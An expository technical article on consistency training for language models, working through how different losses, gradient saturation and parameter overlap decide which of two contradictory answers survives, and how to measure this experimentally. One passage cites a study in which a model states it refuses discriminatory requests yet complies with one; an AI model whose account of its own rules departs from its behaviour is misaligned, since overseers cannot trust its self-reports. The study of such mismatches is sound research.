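# Which side of a contradiction fine-tuning revises in language models

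## Contradictory judgments and what consistency training does to them

A language model can contradict itself when a question is reworded. For example, it might answer yes to "Is Lisbon farther west than Dublin?" and no to "Does Lisbon lie to the west of Dublin?" The questions are equivalent, so one of the answers must be wrong. Consistency training is a family of methods that fine-tune a model to make such answers consistent. If it works, the model gives the same answer to both questions, but that answer may be yes or no. Lisbon is farther west, so the training corrects an error if both answers become yes and adds a second error if both become no.

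The Lisbon pair is invented, but real models behave this way. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They discarded paraphrases that failed two separate checks of meaning and turned off random sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer. In the worst case, a model's results conflicted on 47% of the sets of paraphrases, although average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. This figure only approximates the rate of contradiction, because they graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A set with one refusal could therefore count as conflicting, and a set with two different wrong answers could count as agreement.

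Newer models can be steadier, at least on some material. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on clinical decisions that depend on values. Rewording the text changed under 9% of the decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the same text was repeated.

Contradictions also arise between answers to questions with different meanings. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh et al., 2022) describes a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Changing any one of the three answers would remove the conflict.

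### Credence and log-odds

Here, a model's judgment means its answer to a question worded in a particular way. Each judgment has a probability, because a language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. The last layer of the network outputs a number for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits.

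The model's credence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, a measure of its confidence. A researcher can calculate it by asking the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" and rescaling the probabilities of those two tokens to add up to 1, as in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). If "Yes" has probability 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, with the rest on other tokens, the credence in "Yes" is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9.

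Many companies do not disclose token probabilities, but a researcher can estimate a model's credence in an answer by asking the question many times and counting how often the model gives that answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, which is in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 responses, which gives an estimated credence of 0.99. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, it answered no in 126 of 200, which gives 0.63. One of the two must lie farther south, so the model's usual answers contradict each other.

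Another way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to ask it for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared these stated probabilities with a fuller estimate of confidence inferred from many of the model's responses. A single stated probability accounted for over 90% of the fuller estimate's predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones.

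The log-odds of a credence p are log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm. A credence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, meaning the model is undecided. A credence of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2, and one of 0.99 about 4.6. A credence of 0.3 has log-odds of about −0.85, which is negative because the model leans the other way. For a yes/no question, the log-odds of yes are the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", because the softmax denominator cancels.

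The scale is useful because probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.73, but a credence of 0.99 only to 0.996. On this scale, Gemini's two judgments about the river are 4.6 and 0.5 in favour of no, so the second is far closer to reversing. However, counting responses gives an imprecise estimate when the model is confident. One more no among the 200 answers to the first question would have raised the estimate from 4.6 to 5.3.

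Wagner and Abend (2025) warn in *Express Your Doubts* against treating token probabilities as a model's estimate of how likely something is in the world. Their example is a coin that favours heads. A model that maximises its chance of predicting the toss correctly should answer "heads" every time, so its probability for the word should approach 1 even if the coin often lands tails. The warning matters less for contradictions under training, because fine-tuning acts on the probabilities of answers whether or not they are good estimates of anything else.

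### Pretraining, fine-tuning and gradient descent

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. At each position, training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually follows. The model learns facts in the process because they help it predict text. For example, it is easier to complete "The square root of 4 is" if you know the answer. But the loss scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't measure whether the model gives the same answer to a question and its paraphrase.

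Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. Both methods change parameters that the model also uses for other questions, so an update aimed at one answer can unintentionally alter others. This is called collateral change.

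Both stages use gradient descent. A program works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Course slides from Wellesley College compare this to finding the bottom of a river canyon by repeatedly taking the steepest way down. Some losses have a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any start, but the losses of neural networks generally have many low points, so the final parameters can depend on the initial ones.

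### Scoring how well two answers fit

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for training language models to be self-consistent, put consistency training into a general form. They start from the observation that ordinary training scores each response alone, whereas a contradiction is a relation between responses. Let x₁ and x₂ be two related questions, and let the model answer each in a separate prompt, giving y₁ and y₂. A consistency function φ takes both questions and both answers and returns a higher number the better the answers fit. Training then raises the expected score,

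E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)], with y₁ drawn from p(· | x₁) and y₂ from p(· | x₂),

where p(· | x) is the model's distribution over answers to x and E is the average over many draws.

In the simplest version, φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. Pres and colleagues build this version from two tests, one on the questions and one on the answers. For paraphrases, φ is −1 only if the questions have the same meaning but the answers are not equivalent. A second language model can judge the questions, and a plain text comparison may be enough for the answers. The same construction covers statements that contradict each other, but the answers have to be opposite. A model that accepts "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should reject a statement that places the Meiji era in Japan's feudal period.

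φ does not refer to the truth. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, define consistency training as training that encourages similar outputs across related inputs without requiring labelled targets. This makes it cheap, since no person has to supply the right answers, but it also leaves open which of two contradictory judgments the training will change.

For the Lisbon pair, let p be the model's credence in yes under the first wording and q its credence in yes under the second. Two separately drawn answers disagree with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and the expected score is the negative of that probability. The expected score is −0.66 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and also when p = 0.1 and q = 0.7, because swapping yes and no throughout never changes it. Its maximum is 0, which the model reaches if it is certain of yes under both wordings or certain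 of no under both.

Consistency training can therefore reduce accuracy. When a model gives contradictory answers to a yes/no question and its paraphrase, exactly one is right. If training leads the model to give the wrong answer to both, the score rises from −1 to 0 while the number of right answers falls from one to none. The same can happen with the river and the salt flat, where a consistent model must answer yes to one question and no to the other. The score is the same whichever question gets the yes, but only one arrangement matches the map.

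A model can also reach agreement in other ways. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that it might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself and is of little use. They therefore propose combining consistency training with an ordinary objective, such as imitating correct responses or penalizing departure from a reference model. In one variant, they look for a consistent distribution over answers that is as close as possible to the model's current one, then move the model towards it. Additions like these can break the tie between yes/yes and no/no, but the preference for one side then comes from the added term or the measure of distance, since φ itself is still equal for both.

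### One-sided and two-sided training

The designer can also choose in advance which judgment to revise by using one-sided training, where one judgment is a fixed target and the loss trains only the other. In two-sided training, both judgments can change.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the update rule it derives for a model's descriptions of itself. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct states that it will not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then complies with a request to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. The score becomes equally high whether the model starts to refuse or the stated rule becomes looser. The gradient of the loss has one term for the behaviour and one for the explanation, each multiplied by the same φ. Keeping both terms gives two-sided training. Dropping the explanation term trains the behaviour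 to match the rule, and dropping the behaviour term trains the rule to match the behaviour. The paper also mixes the two with weights λ and 1 − λ, which allows intermediate settings.

The source of the training target also matters. Africa and Mani describe bias-augmented consistency training, which pairs a plain prompt with a copy that adds a cue, such as a user's mistaken suggestion. The model answers the plain prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer to the copy. Researchers who choose this method have therefore decided in advance that the model should keep its answer to the plain prompt. In the Self-CTRL experiments, the target for each side is instead the current model's most probable response, so a target can change during training. The Self-CTRL paper mentions the initial model as an alternative source, which would stay fixed.

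One-sided training can change the judgment used as the fixed target, because both answers come from the same parameters. An update that teaches the model to answer yes to one wording may also disturb its answer to the other. One-sided training determines which way the loss pushes, but only a test after training can show whether the target judgment changed. Some procedures also switch targets during training. Pres and colleagues, for example, suggest treating one side as fixed in each update and alternating between the two. Each update is then one-sided, but both judgments can move over the whole run, so the training as a whole is two-sided.

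### What might decide the surviving side

Once the contradiction is gone, the surviving side is the judgment the model still gives. The open questions are why one side survives rather than the other, and whether the repair is minimal or arbitrary. A minimal repair changes as little as possible by some stated measure, while an arbitrary one depends on factors, such as the random seed, that give no reason to favor either side.

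The training loss could determine which side of a contradiction fine-tuning revises. One-sided losses favour a side by design. Two-sided losses can also favour one in practice, because losses that reward agreement can differ in how strongly they change confident and hesitant answers.

Confidence may also determine which answer changes. It would be reasonable to revise the less confident answer, and Mitchell and colleagues built a system on that principle. It weighs each candidate answer by its odds, p/(1 − p), and searches for the highest-scoring set of compatible answers, so confident answers tend to override less confident ones. But the system selects among a model's answers without changing the model's parameters. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it applies no such rule unless the loss includes one.

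The model's confidence comes from the text it learned from, and an answer that appeared often in pretraining might resist revision more than one that appeared rarely. *VAL-Bench* (2025) suggests that variation and inconsistency in pretraining text could also indicate how firmly a model ought to hold a belief. Its examples are a strong belief that vaccines are good for society and a weak belief that technology is inherently good. This is a proposal about how training might work, and the paper notes that the tools to implement it directly do not yet exist.

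Wording and order could matter for reasons largely unrelated to the content of either answer. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared changes of framing with a baseline of ordinary paraphrases. Retelling a case in value-laden terms changed the answer an average of 21 percentage points more often than paraphrase did, while more vivid narration made no difference beyond the baseline. The river and salt flat questions differ only in which place comes first. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute contradictory answers to such pairs partly to a leaning towards yes or no that comes with the form of the question, though they leave open that a different order may lead the model to draw on different facts. If such a leaning produced one of the two answers, consistency training could carry it over to the other.

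These properties are hard to separate because a claim that is common in pretraining text will often have the higher credence and may also have the more familiar wording. If an answer with all three properties survives training, we can't tell which of them mattered unless the experiment varied them separately.

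## Two conflicting answers under four training losses: a worked calculation

A calculation can isolate the effect of the loss. Let p and q be a model's credences in yes under the two wordings of the Lisbon question. They start at 0.95 and 0.30, so the model gives a confident yes to one wording and a hesitant no to the other. Their log-odds, a and b, start at 2.94 and −0.85. Assume for now that a and b are separate parameters, so that changing one does not change the other.

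Gradient descent lowers a loss L by changing a in proportion to −∂L/∂a and b in proportion to −∂L/∂b. The table lists these negative derivatives at the start of training for four losses, along with the credences the two answers eventually reach.

| Loss | Push on a (confident yes) | Push on b (hesitant no) | Final credences in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference of probabilities | −0.062 | +0.273 | both 0.87 |
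| Squared difference of log-odds | −7.58 | +7.58 | both 0.74 |
| Probability of agreement (maximized) | −0.019 | +0.189 | both approach 1 |
| Cross-entropy, hesitant answer fixed | −0.65 | 0 | both 0.30 |

These figures come from the formulas below, not from a trained model, and assume steps small enough to treat the path as smooth. Only the ratio of the two pushes in each row matters, since a different learning rate would rescale both by the same factor.

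### Three losses that move both answers

The first loss is (p − q)². Its gradient depends on how fast a credence changes with its log-odds, which is dp/da = p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.21 at 0.30, 0.0475 at 0.95 and 0.0099 at 0.99. A very confident credence therefore barely responds to its log-odds, a condition called saturation. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂a = 2(p − q) · p(1 − p) and ∂L/∂b = −2(p − q) · q(1 − q).

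The factor 2(p − q) is common to both, so the hesitant answer moves 0.21/0.0475, or about 4.4, times as fast.

We can find where the two log-odds meet by dividing one equation of motion by the other and integrating. This shows that F(a) + F(b) stays constant along the path, where F(x) = 2x + eˣ − e⁻ˣ. At the start, F(a) is 24.84 and F(b) is −3.60, for a total of 21.24. When the log-odds are equal, each term is half that total, which puts both log-odds at 1.93, or a credence of 0.87. The confident answer's credence falls very little along the way. It is still 0.94 when the hesitant answer's credence reaches 0.5 and that answer is about to flip.

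The second loss, (a − b)², has no saturation factor. Its gradients are 2(a − b) and −2(a − b), so both log-odds move equally fast and meet at their average, 1.05, which is a credence of 0.74. Yes remains the more probable answer only because its log-odds started further from zero. The model's confidence falls much more than under the first loss.

The third loss is the negative of the probability that two separately drawn answers agree, A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which starts at 0.32. Maximizing A also maximizes the expected consistency score, which equals A − 1. Pres and colleagues propose using the score as a reward for policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning. In its basic form, the average step follows the gradient of A:

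∂A/∂a = (2q − 1) · p(1 − p) and ∂A/∂b = (2p − 1) · q(1 − q).

Saturation again slows the confident answer by a factor of 4.4. The push on each answer also depends on how certain the other is. This factor is 0.9 for the hesitant answer and only 0.4 for the confident one, so the two effects together make the hesitant answer move about ten times as fast. The push on a changes sign when q passes 0.5. By then p has fallen only from 0.950 to 0.948, and afterwards both credences rise towards 1. Unlike the squared losses, this loss keeps moving the credences after they become equal. Because it rewards certainty, the model ends up more confident than it was under either wording.

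These three losses preserve different amounts of confidence, but under all of them the more confident answer survives. That answer is yes if p + q is greater than 1 and no if it is less. For the log-odds loss, the final value has the sign of a + b, which is positive exactly when p + q exceeds 1. For the probability loss, F is an increasing function with F(−x) = −F(x), so F(a) + F(b) also has the sign of a + b. For the agreement loss, cosh a − cosh b stays constant, where cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, so the log-odds that starts further from zero never reaches zero and its answer never flips.

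The rule depends on the sum of the starting credences, not on geography. With starting credences of 0.05 and 0.70, the sum is 0.75, and all three losses would lead the model to deny that Lisbon is farther west. If the sum is exactly 1, as with 0.9 and 0.1, the two squared losses leave the model undecided at 0.5. Under the agreement loss, the model starts at an unstable balance point, and random variation in the sampled answers would push it one way or the other, making the repair arbitrary.

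The same differentiation works for other constraints, such as a loss for "if A then B", and one method for aligning answers in two languages has a closed-form optimum.

### Fixing the hesitant answer

One-sided cross-entropy gives a different result, in which the fixed answer is kept however weak it is. If the hesitant answer supplies a fixed target t = 0.30, the loss is −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to a is p − t because the p(1 − p) factor cancels. The push on the confident answer starts at −0.65, and its credence falls to 0.30, so the answer flips to no. If the target is the plain word "No", with t = 0, the push is stronger and the credence falls towards 0.

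Saturation slows the change in the confident answer under some other one-sided methods, though not under this loss. If the hesitant answer stays fixed and policy-gradient training on agreement moves only a, the initial push is in the same direction as under cross-entropy but about 34 times weaker, at 0.019. Pres and colleagues also suggest a one-sided penalty using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, taken from the trained distribution to a fixed one. If the fixed distribution is the current answer to the other wording, the gradient is p(1 − p)(a − b). Its size is 0.18 when the confident answer is being trained and 0.80 when the hesitant one is. The confident answer still flips eventually under these methods, but a short training run might stop before it does.

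Alternating which side is fixed restores the symmetry. With cross-entropy and equal turns, each update moves the trained side's log-odds towards the other side's by p − q. The two credences meet at 0.74, as they do under the log-odds loss.

### Saturation in practical training methods

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) supports the role of saturation. It proves that the expected gradient for an input is near zero when the reward hardly varies between the model's sampled responses, whether the average reward is good or bad. The reward hardly varies when two contradictory answers are both very confident. With credences in yes of 0.99 and 0.01, the sampled answers disagree 98% of the time, so the reward is almost always −1. The push on each log-odds is 0.0097, about a twentieth of the push on the hesitant answer in the main example. Training could therefore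 end before it removed the contradiction.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) weakens this protection. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division multiplies the weight on a prompt by 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the model's success rate on that prompt. Very easy and very hard prompts therefore count for more than they would without the division.

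The Self-CTRL experiments of Pres and colleagues used a GRPO-style method, with each side's most probable answer as the other's reference. For the Lisbon pair, the confident wording would get the reference "no" and the hesitant wording "yes". The pushes would then be proportional to p(1 − p) and q(1 − q), a ratio of 4.4 instead of 10. Dividing each by its standard deviation leaves the square roots, 0.22 and 0.46, a ratio of 2.1. The confident wording's probability of "yes" would fall to 0.93 before the hesitant wording flipped to "yes", after which both references would be "yes". This calculation assumes a simple right-or-wrong reward, while Self-CTRL also used graded scores.

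Adam, the standard optimizer, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. If a and b were separate parameters, Adam would remove most of the difference in their speeds. But a language model's parameters are shared across many prompts, so Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* points out that inputs whose reward varies little still contribute almost nothing to that gradient.

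### When the answers share parameters

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how a training step on one prompt changes the model's prediction for another. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probabilities is

−η × A × K × G,

where η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of the trained prompt. For cross-entropy it is the prediction minus the target, like the p − t above. K is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how far the gradients of the two prompts' logits overlap. A, which is unrelated to the agreement probability, converts the resulting change in the other prompt's logits into a change in its log-probabilities.

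For two yes/no answers, the kernel reduces to three numbers. Let k_aa be the squared length of the gradient of a with respect to all the model's parameters, k_bb the same for b, and k_ab the dot product of the two gradients. One step then changes the log-odds by

Δa = −η(k_aa · ∂L/∂a + k_ab · ∂L/∂b)

Δb = −η(k_ab · ∂L/∂a + k_bb · ∂L/∂b).

The earlier calculation was the special case k_aa = k_bb = 1 and k_ab = 0. If the gradients are still equally long but overlap with a cosine of 0.6, the initial push on the confident answer under the agreement loss changes from −0.019 to −0.019 + 0.6 × 0.189, or +0.094. The confident answer now gains confidence from the first step, because the strong push on the hesitant answer also raises the probability of yes under the other wording. Under the log-odds loss, the opposite pushes partly cancel, so training is 60% slower but ends at the same 0.74. Overlap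 alone doesn't change which side survives, because the situation is symmetric as long as the gradients are equally long, and the rule p + q > 1 still applies.

The same overlap can substantially move the fixed judgment in one-sided training. Suppose cross-entropy lowers the confident answer to a stored target of 0.30. Its log-odds fall by 3.79, and with a cosine of 0.6 the hesitant answer's log-odds fall by 2.27. The model's credence in yes under the hesitant wording drops from 0.30 to 0.04, although that wording was never trained. The model still answers no, but with much more confidence.

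Overlap is less helpful when the answers should be opposite, as with the river and the salt flat. An update that raises yes for one question then also raises yes for the other, which should move towards no. In the same example with the sign of the overlap reversed, the agreement loss initially pushes the confident answer by −0.132, seven times as strongly as with separate parameters.

### How the hesitant answer can win

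Fine-tuning can revise the more confident answer if that answer's gradient is longer. A longer gradient changes the parameters more, and the answer's log-odds also respond more to a parameter change of a given size. The table shows how much longer the confident answer's gradient must be for the hesitant "no" to survive, assuming the two gradients don't overlap.

| Loss | Required ratio of squared lengths, k_aa/k_bb | Required ratio of lengths |
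|---|---|---|
| Squared difference of log-odds | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Squared difference of probabilities | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Probability of agreement | 22.4 | 4.7 |

Saturation therefore makes the outcome more robust. It determines how unequal the gradients can be before the confident answer loses, but it doesn't decide which answer wins when the gradients are equal.

Overlap makes an existing inequality worse. Under the log-odds loss, the two answers meet at

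[(k_bb − k_ab)a + (k_aa − k_ab)b] / (k_aa + k_bb − 2k_ab),

using the starting values of a and b. If the confident answer's gradient is twice as long, so that k_aa = 4 and k_bb = 1, the final credence in yes is 0.48 without overlap. It is 0.41 with a cosine of 0.25 and 0.14 with a cosine of 0.75. In the last case, the hesitant answer moves away from yes throughout training and the confident one follows it down.

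Repetition can have the same effect. If the training schedule updates the confident answer four times as often as the hesitant one, their speeds differ as they would with k_aa = 4, k_bb = 1 and no overlap. Training with the log-odds loss again ends at 0.48, so the answer "no" survives.

A contradiction can also involve more than two wordings. Suppose one wording has a credence in yes of 0.95 and several others have 0.30, with equal gradients and no overlap, and the loss compares every pair. The log-odds loss moves all the answers to their average log-odds, so four wordings at 0.30 are enough to change the confident answer to no. The probability loss requires seven. The agreement loss also requires only four, even though it protected the confident answer most in the previous table, because comparing the 0.30 answers with one another moves them closer to a certain no. Adding paraphrases to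 a training set may therefore change which answer the model ends up giving to the same question.

### What researchers have measured in real models

Several studies measured parts of this calculation, but none tested the Lisbon setup. The existence of overlap is well supported. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into one part that depends on the similarity of the model's internal features and another that depends on how training changes those features. The average cosine between the features of different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. These samples were not paraphrases, so even unrelated prompts are far from having separate parameters. The paper also shows that when features are this similar, the first part of the kernel raises a rewarded token at other prompts, whatever the context. The cosines measure only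 feature similarity, not the full overlap k_ab.

The gradients of paraphrases are probably closer still. *Select or Project?* (2026) used gradient similarity to match a paraphrased training example to its original among five candidates, with 99.3% accuracy. When the model generated its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Gradient overlap therefore depends heavily on the answer as well as the question. These accuracy figures show only how often the original was the closest of the five candidates, not how large the overlap was.

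Gradient overlap also correlates with how well a change spreads to related facts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B and checked facts that should have changed as a result. The correlation, with overlap measured as the cosine between gradients, was as high as 0.85. A statement and its negation had very similar gradients. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with Syria. The calculation predicts this difficulty for answers that should be opposite. However, the evidence is correlational, and the editing methods calculate a targeted change to a few layers instead of fine-tuning the whole model.

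The changes that spread from editing one answer are not very selective. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On average, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also disturbed 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

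Ren and Sutherland tracked the effects of overlap during fine-tuning in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 examples and repeatedly measured the probabilities of other responses to 500 of the same prompts. Rephrased versions of the trained response, which the models never saw in training, became slightly more probable at first and then less probable. As the model learned the trained response, the gradient shrank and did less to raise the probability of the rephrasings, while the trained response's growing probability continued to lower that of other responses. A calculation with only yes and no as possible answers leaves out this competition among many responses.

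It also leaves out what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely response, most of the lost probability goes to the response that was already most likely. They proved this for a simple classifier and observed it in direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one response over another. For questions with many possible answers, an agreement score of −1 could therefore make the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is the consistent one.

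The evidence on gradient length is less direct. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained on several tasks at once with GRPO. In Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient length for programming was up to 15 times that for a set of mathematics problems, and for basic arithmetic it was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics. Neither the gain in reward nor the length of the prompts explained the differences. A ratio of 15 would reverse the Lisbon result under both squared losses, and 33 would reverse it under all three. But Wu and colleagues compared tasks, and their gradients include the effect of the reward, so the figures do not estimate k_aa/k_bb for two paraphrases, which may be much closer to 1. When Qin and colleagues expressed one fact in three ways, the gradient sizes had a very similar distribution across the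 layers of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but this was a single example.

The calculation also assumes that the kernel stays constant. Ren and Sutherland consider this too strong for language models and assume only that the relative influence of one example on others is fairly stable. They confirmed this in a small image classifier. Computing the full kernel for language models would have taken too much compute, so they tracked a lower bound on it, which was also fairly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the stronger assumption is reasonable. If a penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, fine-tuning behaves much like regression with a fixed kernel. The fixed numbers k_aa, k_bb and k_ab are therefore more reliable for a light repair than for long training that changes the model's features.

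## How to tell which side moved and whether the repair was small

The calculation started from two exact credences and followed each one through training. With a real model, researchers have to estimate the credences, and the estimates contain noise and depend on wording. They therefore need a before-and-after comparison that allows for both:

1. Write several versions of each question, and keep some of them out of training.
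2. Ask the model every version, record the credences, and select the pairs whose judgments contradict each other.
3. Measure the selected pairs again before training, and note which side is less confident.
4. Train the model on the versions that were not held out.
5. Ask the held-out versions again and compare the answers with those from before training.

The wording distinguishes the two sides of the Lisbon pair, so the versions should differ only in the surrounding text, such as the instruction to answer yes or no.

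### Recording the judgments

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence in a claim as

credence = assent / (assent + dissent),

where assent is the total probability of all affirmative replies to "Is it the case that…?" and dissent is the total for negative ones. Using only "yes" and "no", as in the earlier examples, approximates this. Both versions leave out refusals and evasive replies, which can be most of what a model would write. The base versions of Gemma 3 in *Represented but misread* (2026) put only 18–32% of their probability on the two answer words. It is therefore worth recording the share of other replies separately.

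Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measure a model's lean towards yes or no by asking two questions that should get opposite answers, adding the model's probabilities of answering yes, and subtracting 1. A model with no lean scores 0. For the river and the salt flat, the score is −0.62, a strong lean towards no, assuming every response other than no was yes. Training that only weakened this lean could flip the less confident judgment without changing anything the model had learned about geography.

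Asking a model each question once is not enough to detect changes reliably. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. A question counted as changed only if its accuracy shifted by more than 1.96 times the estimated standard error of the difference. For the Llama pair, comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the questions that had changed by this standard, and 25% of the questions it flagged as changed did not meet the standard.

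The second measurement before training is necessary because some pairs in the sample look contradictory only because of noise. An estimate happened to fall on the wrong side of 0.5, and the two answers will often agree the next time, with or without training. Cacioli describes a similar effect, regression toward the middle. Among the questions that the older Llama model got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved.

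### The flip table

After training, each pair falls into one of four groups: the first judgment flipped, the second flipped, both flipped, or neither did. To test the effect of confidence, we can relabel the two judgments as the less confident one and the more confident one. The table gives invented results for 1,000 contradictory pairs, with a control run.

| Outcome | Consistency training | Control run | Difference |
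|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident side flips | 620 | 300 | +320 |
| More confident side flips | 180 | 20 | +160 |
| Both flip | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Neither flips | 180 | 670 | −490 |

Consistency training removed 800 contradictions, and the more confident judgment survived in 620 of them, or 77.5%. Coin tosses would give about 400, with a standard deviation of 14, so the result isn't chance. In another 20 pairs, training reversed both judgments, which left them contradictory. A consistency score would not distinguish these from the 180 pairs that didn't change.

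*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends counting recoveries and regressions separately because they can cancel out in an overall accuracy score. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but 11.0% of the questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. For contradictory pairs, a second table could therefore count the right and wrong surviving answers separately.

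### What would have flipped anyway

The control run fine-tunes another copy of the model for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, but without the consistency loss. This control matters because any fine-tuning disturbs a model's answers, and a small disturbance is enough to reverse a weak answer.

Suppose training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every log-odds. A judgment that starts at −0.85, like the hesitant answer about Lisbon, would flip about 20% of the time. One that starts at 2.94 would flip about 0.2% of the time. Noise alone can therefore produce a table in which the more confident side almost never flips, even if the loss has no effect.

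In the invented control run, 320 contradictions disappeared without any reward for consistency. Subtracting them leaves 320 extra flips on the less confident side and 160 on the more confident one, a ratio of 2 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1. Confidence still seems to matter, but much less than the first column suggests. The subtraction works only for totals, because we can't tell which of the 620 pairs would have flipped anyway.

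Huang and Zhang used the same kind of control to study how models respond when a user disagrees with them. They replayed each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the rate at which answers changed in the replays from the rate with the objection. In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers without an objection. The effect of an objection was nearly 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on those where its initial answers all agreed.

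Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied answers that were right before a model update and wrong after it. The old model's low confidence only partly explained these changes, and the relationship was weaker on harder tasks. A control run is therefore safer than a correction calculated from the starting credences.

### Whether another run would give the same result

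A single training run can't show whether a repair is arbitrary, because which side survives may depend on the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Researchers need to repeat the run with different seeds and check whether the same side of each contradictory pair survives. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly used three seeds to study cognitive biases and took a majority vote on the direction of each bias.

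Fine-tuning runs with similar overall accuracy can differ in their individual answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks. On average, two runs agreed on 98% of the answers in a sentiment task but only 68% in COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects. Even 68% overstates the stability, because two runs with COPA's average accuracy of 73% and unrelated errors would still agree on about 60% of the answers.

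Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two runs both repair a set of pairs, and the more confident side survives in 77.5% of them in each run. By chance alone, the runs would agree on 0.775² + 0.225², or 65%, of the pairs. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is only 0.14. If they agree on 90%, it is 0.71. At 70% agreement, confidence affects how often each side survives overall, but the seed still has a large influence on which pairs go against the trend.

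A repair can be arbitrary even when agreement between seeds is high. If training always keeps the answer to whichever question mentions Lisbon first, every seed may give the same result for a reason unrelated to geography. So researchers also need to vary the wording and order of the questions between runs.

### Measuring the size of a repair

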